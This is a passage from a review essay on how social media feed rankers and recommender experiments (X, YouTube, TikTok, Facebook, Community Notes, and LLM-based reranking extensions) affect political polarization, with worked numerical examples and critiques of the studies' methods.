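| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

These correlations are weak, and the mismatch for Republicans is so small that it disappeared in the replication. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers wrote that the promoted content was more than four times more misaligned for Democrats. That ratio is of little use because the Republican figure is close to zero and changes sign between the two studies. The gap between the parties is better supported because it appeared in both.

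Epstein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to replies. People like and repost what they agree with, but they reply to posts they object to as well. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet Twitter's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. If a Democrat argues with posts about border security, for example, the ranker predicts more replies from this person to similar posts and shows more of them, which leads to more arguments. If Democrats on X come across more posts they object to than Republicans do, this loop would affect them more.

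The study doesn't test whether the loop operates. Its individual-level data cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, there would be only about 65 to divide between the parties. The party gap may also have a simpler explanation. If X promoted posts about tradition and security to everyone equally, users who care less about those values would have the larger mismatch even if they never replied to anything. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that the mechanism needs a causal test, although their article for general readers called it "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) went further and reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table contradicts this for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement.

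Better support for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said in response to the study that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier added that X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. No outside audit has confirmed the size of that reduction. But if X did make the change, the 2024 data reflect an earlier version of the ranker.

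The research team has built a browser extension that reorders the feed by users' stated values. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of shared values. The earlier Twitter audit supports this concern because its preference-based feed removed posts attacking the reader's side but kept posts attacking the other side.

### Whether YouTube leads viewers to extremes

A chronological feed is a less natural baseline for YouTube, which recommends many videos from channels a viewer has never subscribed to. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) instead compared recommendations with what real people went on to watch. They took viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users and had four bots watch the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information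 about all four. For the next 60 videos, one bot kept following the person's history. The second always chose the top suggestion beside the video, the third chose at random from the first 30 suggestions there, and the fourth chose at random from the first 15 on the home page.

On average, the three bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied a real person's viewing, the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube pushed viewers towards extremes. The difference was small for people with centrist histories and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60 they watched. The bots also didn't drift towards more partisan videos the longer they followed recommendations. The main test used 125 histories, 93 of them with heavy far-right viewing, and another test with far-left histories gave similar results.

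In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar suggestions within 30 to 40 videos watched. On the home page, a few remained even after 90, and their number fell more slowly for bots with longer far-right histories.

This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube draws passive viewers to the extremes. It is weaker evidence about active viewers, because a real partisan doesn't choose at random, and a list that is moderate on average can still include the most extreme video that person will watch all week. YouTube also influenced the bot that copied a person, because some of the videos that person originally watched probably came from recommendations. The results apply to the system after YouTube changed it in 2019, and they rely on labels for whole channels, which have the same faults as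 any source label.

Researchers also dispute whether YouTube's recommendations favour one party. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 new accounts, with 60 bots for each of six political groups from far left to far right, and found that recommendations leaned left. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object to bot audits that record biased recommendations without accounting for what the viewer would otherwise have watched. If the viewer's own choices would have been just as slanted, the recommender has not increased the slant.

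The objection is correct about causes, but it doesn't rule out a left lean. A recommender could draw viewers from both extremes towards a middle that is somewhat left of centre. This would be hard to detect in the counterfactual-bot study because its scale sets zero at the average partisan score. If the average video leans left, a left-leaning list looks neutral on that scale. The two findings are therefore compatible, and determining whether the recommender leans left would require an agreed definition of the political centre.

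On TikTok, the reported skew is in the other direction, toward Republicans. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) measured it as the share of Republican-aligned videos in bots' feeds minus the share of Democratic-aligned ones. The study also modelled what the feeds would have contained if recommendations depended only on public figures such as views, shares, comments and followers. This check is useful because a skew that popularity explains calls for a different remedy from one that it doesn't. It still can't identify deliberate favouritism, because TikTok also ranks by private signals, such as how long each person watches, that outsiders can't include in their models.

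### How ranking can change what people publish

All these audits take the supply of posts as given. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this omits an important effect. Ranking rewards some messages with attention, people who post learn which ones, and the material available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson uses this effect to explain how the risk to the whole information environment can be serious even though experiments on individual users have had mixed results, including one in which X's ranked feed shifted some political opinions.

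An invented example shows how a comparison of feeds can miss this. Before a platform introduces engagement ranking, 10% of the posts in its chronological feed are hostile. Publishers then notice that insults reach more people, and write more of them. Five years later, 20% of posts in the chronological feed are hostile, and 30% in the ranked feed. An audit comparing the two feeds would find a difference of 10 percentage points. But ranking has raised hostility by 20 points for users of the ranked feed and by 10 points for users of the chronological feed, whom the audit would record as unaffected.

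Experiments on users have the same limitation. If researchers switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed, publishers have no reason to write differently, so those people and the control group both still see posts written to rank well. Milli and colleagues make this point about their own audit and suggest that the long-term effects on anger and hostility could be larger than those they measured.

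The argument that ranking systems influence what publishers produce is sound, but the evidence for the size of the effect is indirect. The former Fox News producer who posted divisive material to get comments is one example of a publisher responding to a ranker. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that the feedback audiences give content producers is by far the largest effect of social media, but he draws this conclusion from his own model of supply and demand.

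Experiments that change the rewards provide more direct evidence. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) propose rewarding users for posting and sharing accurate information, and report that such a change reduced misinformation in their research while maintaining engagement. This suggests that people adjust what they share when the rewards change. However, the finding concerns accuracy, and an accurate post can be as partisan as a false one. Ordinary users may also respond differently from a newsroom with a traffic target.

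Some evidence suggests that ranking alone doesn't explain why lower-quality news does well. ScienceBlog describes a study of seven platforms in which links to lower-quality news drew more likes and reshares than links to higher-quality news from the same account. The pattern also held on Mastodon, which shows posts chronologically. A publisher there could learn from likes alone that poor-quality news does well. Ranking probably reinforces this because engagement then also brings more viewers, but the audience's preferences would remain without it.

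To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to follow the same publishers before and after a platform changes its ranker, and compare them with similar publishers on a platform that made no change. X's changes to how it treats replies would be a good opportunity for such a study. If Clementson is right, accounts that depend on provoking replies should gradually change what they write.

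### How Community Notes finds agreement without party labels

Community Notes, which began at Twitter as Birdwatch, lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm selects those that people with different viewpoints find helpful and shows them to everyone. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. This is a form of bridging, although it selects notes and doesn't affect the order of the feed.

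The model, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced, predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

In the original version, a rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "unhelpful". The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The second, iᵤ, is the leniency of rater u. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when they have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The term iₙ is the helpfulness of note n after allowing for who rated it. A note qualifies for display if iₙ is at least 0.40.

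The system starts with a mostly empty table of ratings and adjusts all its parameters until its predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible. Where raters divide mainly over politics, its viewpoint scale comes to track political leaning, even though nobody tells the system which party users support. A feed's ranker can learn political leaning from likes in much the same way.

Suppose ten people rate each of two notes. Some raters have a viewpoint factor of 1 and the others −1. All have average leniency (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2.

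| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from raters at 1 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" from raters at −1 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Total "helpful" | 80% | 80% |
| Viewpoint factor, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, iₙ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reaches 0.40 | No | Yes |

The notes would tie under a majority vote. For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for one side and 0 for the other, so 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.3, so fₙ = 0.5. For Note B, both sides average 0.8, so fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a note that divides raters gets a large factor and a small helpfulness score, while one that both sides like gets a small factor and a large helpfulness score.

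Real estimates also include a penalty for large values, which limits the effect of a few ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for iₙ and 0.03 for fₙ. The difference matters when only one camp has rated a note. If every rater's viewpoint is 1 and all say "helpful", iₙ + fₙ should equal 0.8, but the ratings don't determine how to divide the total. The split with the smallest penalty puts five times as much on viewpoint as on helpfulness, which gives iₙ = 0.13 and fₙ = 0.67. However many supporters one camp recruits, the note's iₙ stays far below 0.40 until people with other viewpoints also find it helpful.

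*Birdwatch* reported that notes chosen this way can improve readers' understanding and reduce the spread of misinformation. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* re-ran the core model and concluded that an algorithm can also make moderation less polarized. Neither result means that readers came to dislike the other party less. Outsiders can check these claims more easily than claims about X's feed because the code and ratings are public. For instance, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reproduced the scores to study how stable the raters' consensus is.

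The scores can rest on very few ratings. In the first Birdwatch data, half of all notes had four or fewer, so one or two more could change a note's position considerably. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) criticises the core model for giving careless and careful raters equal weight. It proposes a version intended to need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate.

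A single scale is another limitation. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X uses only one dimension to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more as the data grow. Raters might split by party on most notes but by nationality on notes about a war. A model whose only scale is party could then mistake a note that only one nationality supports for one with broad appeal, because its supporters come from both parties. The deployed system has extra safeguards, including separate models for particular topics and groups and a rule that a note's viewpoint factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A would fail that rule as well.

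Agreement is also distinct from accuracy. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that notes scoring below 0.4 stay hidden from the public. An accurate correction can therefore stay hidden because one camp rejects it, most likely on the most divisive subjects. A news ranker that applied the same rule would hold back contemptuous posts that only one side enjoys, but also well-sourced reports that one side would prefer not to read.

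## Experiments that change the order or the sources of news

An audit can show that a ranker favours hostile or one-sided posts, but not that reading them changes anyone's politics. To test that, researchers give randomly chosen people a different selection of news and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would explain, the news must be the cause. Some of these experiments last half an hour and use articles the researchers collected. Others change people's real feeds for weeks or months.

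### Reading for half an hour

Ludwig, Grote and colleagues (2023), in *Divided by the Algorithm?*, built three working news recommenders and tested them on 750 internet users in Germany. This experiment, mentioned earlier, found no overall effect on polarization but some signs of an effect among people who read for longer. In each of four rounds, participants saw the headlines and opening words of six articles about refugees and migration and chose one to read. The researchers removed the outlets' names and logos. A control group always chose from random articles. The basic recommender offered articles whose wording resembled what the person had already read, and the other two also factored in tone.

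To measure tone, a language model gave each article a score s between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). The recommender designed for a balanced tone ranked articles by

score = similarity × (1 − |s|)

An angry article with a similarity of 0.6 and a tone of −0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A sober article with a similarity of 0.4 and a tone of −0.1 scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so it ranks higher even though it is less similar to what the person has read. The negative version ranked harsher articles higher instead.

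Compared with random articles, none of the three recommenders changed affective polarization, the extremity of people's views on immigration, or how divided they thought the country was. This is some evidence that recommending similar articles doesn't polarize people in one sitting, but it is a weak test of the filter bubble. Articles for and against admitting refugees use many of the same words, so a recommender that matches wording can easily follow one with the other.

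The signs of an effect with longer reading also need caution. Reading times ranged only from 2 to about 33 minutes, because the researchers excluded anyone outside that range. Participants chose how long to read, and people who spend longer on grim articles about migration may differ from those who skim them. The researchers also tested three recommenders against four outcomes, and two of the 12 tests gave significant results. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 0.6 on average.

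In a later experiment, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave the recommender information about political leaning. For *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, they asked people in Germany and the United States to rate articles on migration, and sorted the raters into left, centre, right and uninterested in politics. New participants, 1,786 in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, then read five articles each. A matching recommender offered articles liked by raters from the reader's own group. A balanced recommender offered half from those liked by the reader's own group and half from those liked by the other groups. A control group again got random articles.

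The matching recommender made moderates' views on immigration slightly more extreme in both countries. The researchers measured extremity as the distance between people's answers to 12 statements and the neutral midpoint. The estimates imply a rise of about 0.13 points for someone in the political centre (the standard deviation was about 0.7) and roughly no effect for someone at either extreme. The researchers conclude that only moderates are susceptible, but the difference between moderates and people with stronger views was not statistically significant in either country. The evidence for a small effect is therefore stronger than the evidence about whom it affects.

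The matching recommender did not change affective polarization, which concerns feelings towards the parties, in either country. In Germany, the balanced recommender lowered it by about 5.5 degrees for people in the centre and raised it by about 2 degrees for people at the extremes. The American results showed a similar but non-significant tendency.

What people read does not easily explain these results. With the matching recommender, an average of 3.7 out of five articles that German centrists read were ones their own group had liked. The average was 3.5 with the balanced recommender and 1.6 with random articles. These centrists therefore read almost the same mix with both recommenders, yet one appeared to affect policy views and the other feelings. The difference may be due to the headlines that people saw but did not open, or to chance. Only right-wing participants read a clearly more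 mixed selection when offered one. In the United States, they chose 4.8 articles liked by their own group from the matching recommender and 2.0 from the balanced one.

### The same articles in a different order

Sergaš, Tkalčič and Ferwerda (2026), in *Evaluating Depolarization-Oriented News Ranking Strategies Using LLM-Generated Articles*, recruited 100 people online to read the same five articles on gun laws and varied only the order. GPT-4 wrote the articles to range from strong support for gun freedom to strong support for gun control, with a neutral article in the middle. The researchers dropped ten people who failed a comprehension check. They gave a baseline order to a randomly chosen 15% of participants and assigned everyone else one of two orders designed for people with their starting opinion.

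| Order of the articles | Readers' starting opinion | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Any | 12 |
| Opposing articles between agreeing ones | Gun freedom | 1 |
| Alternating sides | Gun freedom | 4 |
| From gun freedom to gun control | Neutral | 7 |
| From gun control to gun freedom | Neutral | 12 |
| Opposing articles between agreeing ones | Gun control | 29 |
| Alternating sides | Gun control | 23 |

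The groups add up to 88, although the researchers report a final sample of 90. No order detectably changed readers' positions on guns or their feelings towards people on either side.

We can learn little from that result because the groups are so small. If the only reader in a group moves five points on a thermometer, nobody can tell whether the order caused the change or the reader placed the slider slightly differently the second time. The usual test compares the average change with how much the changes vary between people, which can't be measured with one person. Even the larger groups help little, because comparing the group of 29 with the 12 baseline readers has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. Researchers have found shifts of around a tenth of that on real platforms.

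The comparisons also mix the effect of order with the effect of readers' starting opinions. The baseline group included readers with any starting opinion, while each other group included only readers who shared one opinion. The baseline order also switched back and forth between the sides, so the specially designed orders were compared with a sequence that was already mixed.

More participants would fix the statistical weakness, but the deeper limitation is that everyone had to read all five articles. On a real feed, order matters mainly because people stop before they reach the bottom, so the ranking determines which articles they never see. Sergaš and colleagues deliberately excluded this effect to isolate the influence of sequence, and they warn against concluding that ranking in general has no effect.

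### Following the other side

Researchers have tried adding content from the other side on real platforms, with opposite results. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week about a range of social policy issues. A week later, they offered a random subset money to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians, commentators and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became noticeably more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot moved slightly to the left, but not by enough to rule out chance.

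Ro'ee Levy's 2021 experiment on Facebook suggested the opposite. Levy offered people subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, whose posts could then appear in their feeds. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that two months of news from the other side reduced affective polarization. Levy also found that Facebook's ranker limited people's exposure to such news.

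These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of polarization. Bail and colleagues measured policy views, while Levy found warmer feelings towards the opposing party but no effect on political opinions.

The type of account probably matters too. The systematic review points out that Levy used news outlets, unlike the Twitter experiment. Politicians and commentators often attack the other party, whereas a news outlet with a clear leaning also publishes plenty of ordinary reporting. In the later trial by Stray and colleagues, inserting posts from credible and politically varied news outlets was one of two changes that significantly reduced polarization on their own, which fits this explanation. But nobody has randomly assigned people to opposing politicians or opposing newspapers within one experiment, and Levy's study and the Twitter experiment also differed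 in platform, period and incentives. The two studies do show that "more content from the other side" is too vague an instruction for a ranker. A system that picks opposing posts by predicted engagement would be closer to the Twitter bot than to Levy's subscriptions.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments came from a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The academics registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication.

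Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, began by measuring how much of what American users saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources. The median user got 50.4% from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%.

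The researchers then reduced like-minded content for a random half of their participants from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In all, 23,377 people completed the experiment. Facebook's own classifier estimated each user's leaning, and each page or group got the average leaning of its audience. This is a form of source label, so a gardening group with mostly conservative members counted as conservative. The ranker moved down everything from like-minded sources as far as it could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

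| Share of what participants saw | Control | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources with no clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |

Participants still preferred their own side. They were more likely to react to a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to react to a post from the other side. They spent about as much time on Facebook as the control group.

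Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure. In a commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

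That is fair for one-sidedness, but the experiment hardly tested the effect of hostile posts. Participants saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, of which only three or four were political if politics made up the usual 7%. They also saw just over one fewer uncivil post a day. If contemptuous posts make people dislike the other party, there was little reason to expect such a small reduction to change much.

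A companion study by Guess and colleagues (2023), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched people to a chronological feed for the same three months. It had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the team expected this to reduce polarization on issues. The chronological feed lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but did not detectably affect polarization or other political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same project, removed political ads for six weeks before the election and also found no effect on polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

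A chronological feed is an imprecise test of the filter-bubble hypothesis because it changes many things at once. On Facebook, it brought more varied content but also more untrustworthy content. Ludwig and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that these changes may have cancelled each other out, in which case the null result would not count against the hypothesis. The experiment that demoted like-minded sources avoids much of this problem because it changed the mix of sources while also reducing misinformation and incivility. That study should have found any large effect of one-sidedness over three months.

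### Emergency measures in the comparison feed

The control group saw a feed that Meta had temporarily altered. Around the election, the company introduced 63 "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, many of them meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that this undermines the comparison with a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Readers could conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, when some of the protection came from measures Meta later withdrew.

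Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November, until early March. About 51 of the experiment's 91 days were in that period. As a rough illustration, suppose that untrustworthy content makes up 100 units of the chronological feed and 59 of the ranked one. If emergency measures lowered the ranked figure by 24% for 51 days and had no effect before that, the ranked feed would have averaged about 68 units without them. It would then have had 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 41% less. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and false claims probably surged after the election.

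The objection matters less for the attitude results. In the experiment on like-minded sources, the emergency measures applied to both groups, so the comparison between them still holds, but only for a feed with those measures in place. In the chronological experiment, the measures may have made the ranked feed less harmful than usual, in which case leaving it would have helped less than leaving the usual one. Bagchi and colleagues have no evidence on attitudes, so this is only a possibility.

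Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that results might differ "if a different content ranking system were used", but readers can't tell from this that the ranking system changed halfway through the experiment. The dispute later widened to Meta's influence over the project. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, project members González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly rejected the claim that the academics had let Meta control how they coded variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

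Both sides have a point. The safeguards over analysis and publication were real, and Meta could hardly have manufactured null results across several preregistered experiments without the academics noticing unusual data. But the academics depended on Meta to tell them what its ranker was doing, and outsiders still don't know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

### Turning X's ranker on and off

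Researchers can avoid that dependence on a company when the platform offers a choice of feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited American users of X in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned each participant to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of starting to use the ranked feed separately from the effect of giving it up.

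The table shows how much each switch changed the share of people with a given opinion or habit, in percentage points, compared with similar people who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
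| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows political activists | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the changes in the middle column except the last are statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranker on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift.

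Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification. A shift to the right polarizes a population only if it moves the camps apart. This one seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. If so, the ranker widened the policy gap between the parties without making them dislike each other more. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test this reliably.

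To see what the ranker changed, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, a typical ranked feed had about three extra conservative posts, one extra liberal post and six extra posts from political activists. It also had 15 fewer posts from news organisations, a drop of more than half. The promoted posts were more popular, averaging about 13,200 likes compared with 2,800. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the ranker was promoting engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative at the time.

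The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone who tries the ranked feed comes across conservative activists and follows a few, and those activists still appear after the person returns to the chronological feed. As evidence, the researchers examined what participants' chronological feeds would contain after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had started using the ranker than for people who had not.

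This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. No participant started using the ranker during the experiment and then stopped, so the persistence of its effect is inferred from other people who had used it for longer. People who choose a chronological feed may also react to a ranked one differently from other people. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it cannot correct for differences in personality. It is also unclear how much of the opinion shift came from new follows, because the share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, which is less than the change in some opinions.

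These results also come from one summer on one platform. X has since replaced much of its ranker, and a newer version could promote different content. The results do show that a ranker can change political opinions within seven weeks without changing feeling-thermometer ratings. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a shorter experiment on the same platform, compared a week of each type of feed. The news that people saw changed, but their attitudes towards their information environment were more stable.

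### What the null results leave open

A null result rules out only effects above a certain size, and only for the change tested and the people studied. The experiment on like-minded sources was unusually precise, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on any of their eight measures. In the American sample from the 2025 recommender study, one standard deviation of the thermometer gap was about 40 degrees, so 0.12 would be nearly 5 degrees, or about eight years of growth at the recent American rate of 0.6 degrees a year. For affective polarization among the participants themselves, the like-minded-sources experiment could detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations, or less than one degree.

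Other experiments have shifted partisan feelings by more than that. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did so within ten days by changing how much hostile content people saw on X. The null result on Facebook is therefore good evidence that cutting like-minded sources by a third doesn't cool partisan feelings within a few months, but it isn't evidence that other changes to a feed can't.

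Even this precision is not enough to show what ranking has done over many years. Suppose, as an extreme case, that feeds caused all of the growth in American affective polarization and that the experiment completely stopped their influence. If existing hostility didn't fade, the treated group would miss three months of growth, or 0.15 degrees, which is far below what the study could detect. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed for people who had joined Facebook more recently, but they accept that their design cannot measure effects that build up over years. For ethical reasons, they also tested only a reduction in like-minded content, and an increase might do more harm than a reduction does good.

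The field experiments also changed the feeds of at most tens of thousands of people, on platforms with many millions of users. Such experiments give publishers no reason to write differently, and participants' friends keep their usual feeds, whereas a platform-wide change would affect everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates changing the feed for different shares of users and measures the effect on the whole network. With a chronological feed, simulated users engaged less on average but spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed. If real users did the same, a few prominent accounts would lose some of their audience, an effect that an experiment on scattered individuals can't reproduce. The simulation doesn't track attitudes, though.

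Habits formed before an experiment could also hide an effect. Most participants in the Meta studies had used ranked feeds for years, so they resemble the people who switched X's ranker off. If they had already followed the accounts that the ranker recommended, a chronological feed would keep showing them those accounts. This could explain the null result for the chronological feed. It is a weaker explanation for the other Facebook experiment, which demoted posts from like-minded accounts even if people already followed them. Habit could explain that result only if people's attitudes had already hardened or they got enough content they agreed with elsewhere.

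An average effect of zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. If a change lowers the thermometer gap by 4 degrees for half of a sample and raises it by 4 for the other half, the average doesn't move. In the German recommender experiment, balanced news seemed to calm people in the centre and irritate people at the extremes. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences in effects by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and previous exposure. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so large opposite effects between these subgroups are unlikely.

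A strong effect on very few people would be much harder to find. If a feed raised the thermometer gap by 30 degrees for one user in 100 and left everyone else unchanged, the average would rise by 0.3 degrees, probably too small a change for even the Facebook study to detect. But Facebook had 231 million monthly adult users in the United States at the time, so an effect on 1% of them would change the views of 2.3 million people.

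## Field experiments in which language models judge the content

The 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources barely changed how much hostility people saw. To test whether hostile posts make people dislike the other party, researchers need to find those posts in each feed and move them, whoever wrote them. Language models can now find the posts while a page loads, and a browser extension lets researchers move them without the platform's help.

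### How an extension reorders a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers and receives about 35, including five advertisements, as structured data. It normally displays them in the order they arrive. Piccardi and colleagues wrote an extension that takes over the browser function through which the page receives this data. The extension holds the posts back and sends them to the researchers' server, where language models score them. The server returns the same data in a new order, and the page displays it as if it had come straight from X.

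Scoring the posts made the feed take about three seconds longer to open. The control group's feed had the same delay but kept its original order, so the delay can't explain a difference between the groups. In a later, larger experiment, Stray and colleagues limited their rankers to half a second. They also slowed everyone's feeds gradually over the two weeks before the reordering began, so that a sudden delay would not drive people away.

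Like any reranker, an extension can only reorder what the platform supplies, so researchers who want to add posts must collect them separately. Stray and colleagues left advertisements and uncaptioned videos in place because their rankers had no text to score. The biggest limitation is that the method works in desktop browsers but not in phone apps, where most social media use takes place.

### One post through the classifier

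Piccardi and colleagues looked for posts that express *antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (AAPA), a set of eight attitudes taken from an earlier study of threats to democracy. A small, fast model first picked out the political posts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, and a post with at least four yeses counted as AAPA.

An invented post might read, "Their voters are traitors. Don't make deals with them, don't invite them to dinner, and don't believe their crime figures." The classifier would probably give the following answers.

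| Does the post express... | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party's supporters | Yes | "Traitors" |
| Support for undemocratic practices | No | |
| Support for partisan violence | No | |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | No | |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | Yes | "Don't make deals" |
| Distrust of people in general | No | It attacks only one party's voters |
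| Unwillingness to mix with the other side | Yes | "Don't invite them to dinner" |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Yes | "Don't believe their crime figures" |

The post scores 4, so it counts as AAPA. Without the remark about crime figures, it would score 3 and keep its position.

To reduce exposure, the server moves an AAPA post down by its position times its score times 10. If this post, with its score of 4, was third in the feed, it would move down 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, so most people would never reach it, but anyone who scrolled far enough in one session still could. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

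None of the eight questions is about which party a post supports, but the classifier flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. Republicans may have had more hostile feeds, or GPT-3.5 may have judged right-leaning posts more strictly, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

A post can also meet the threshold of four without containing anything antidemocratic, because dislike of opponents, unwillingness to mix with them, general distrust and biased evaluation of facts tend to occur together. The prompt defines biased evaluation broadly enough to include messages that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most opinion columns. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds counted as AAPA. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a large class of partisan posts, most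 of them probably far milder than a call for violence.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. They accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. They left everyone's feed unaltered for three days. For the next seven, they ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One moved AAPA posts down, and the other added more of them. 1,256 people finished, 727 in the first experiment and 529 in the second.

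The server chose the added posts from those that X had recommended in the previous 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning. It picked at random from the 100 with the highest AAPA scores. Unlike the version that reduced exposure, this one required data on each user's politics, because it was meant to show people hostile posts from their own side.

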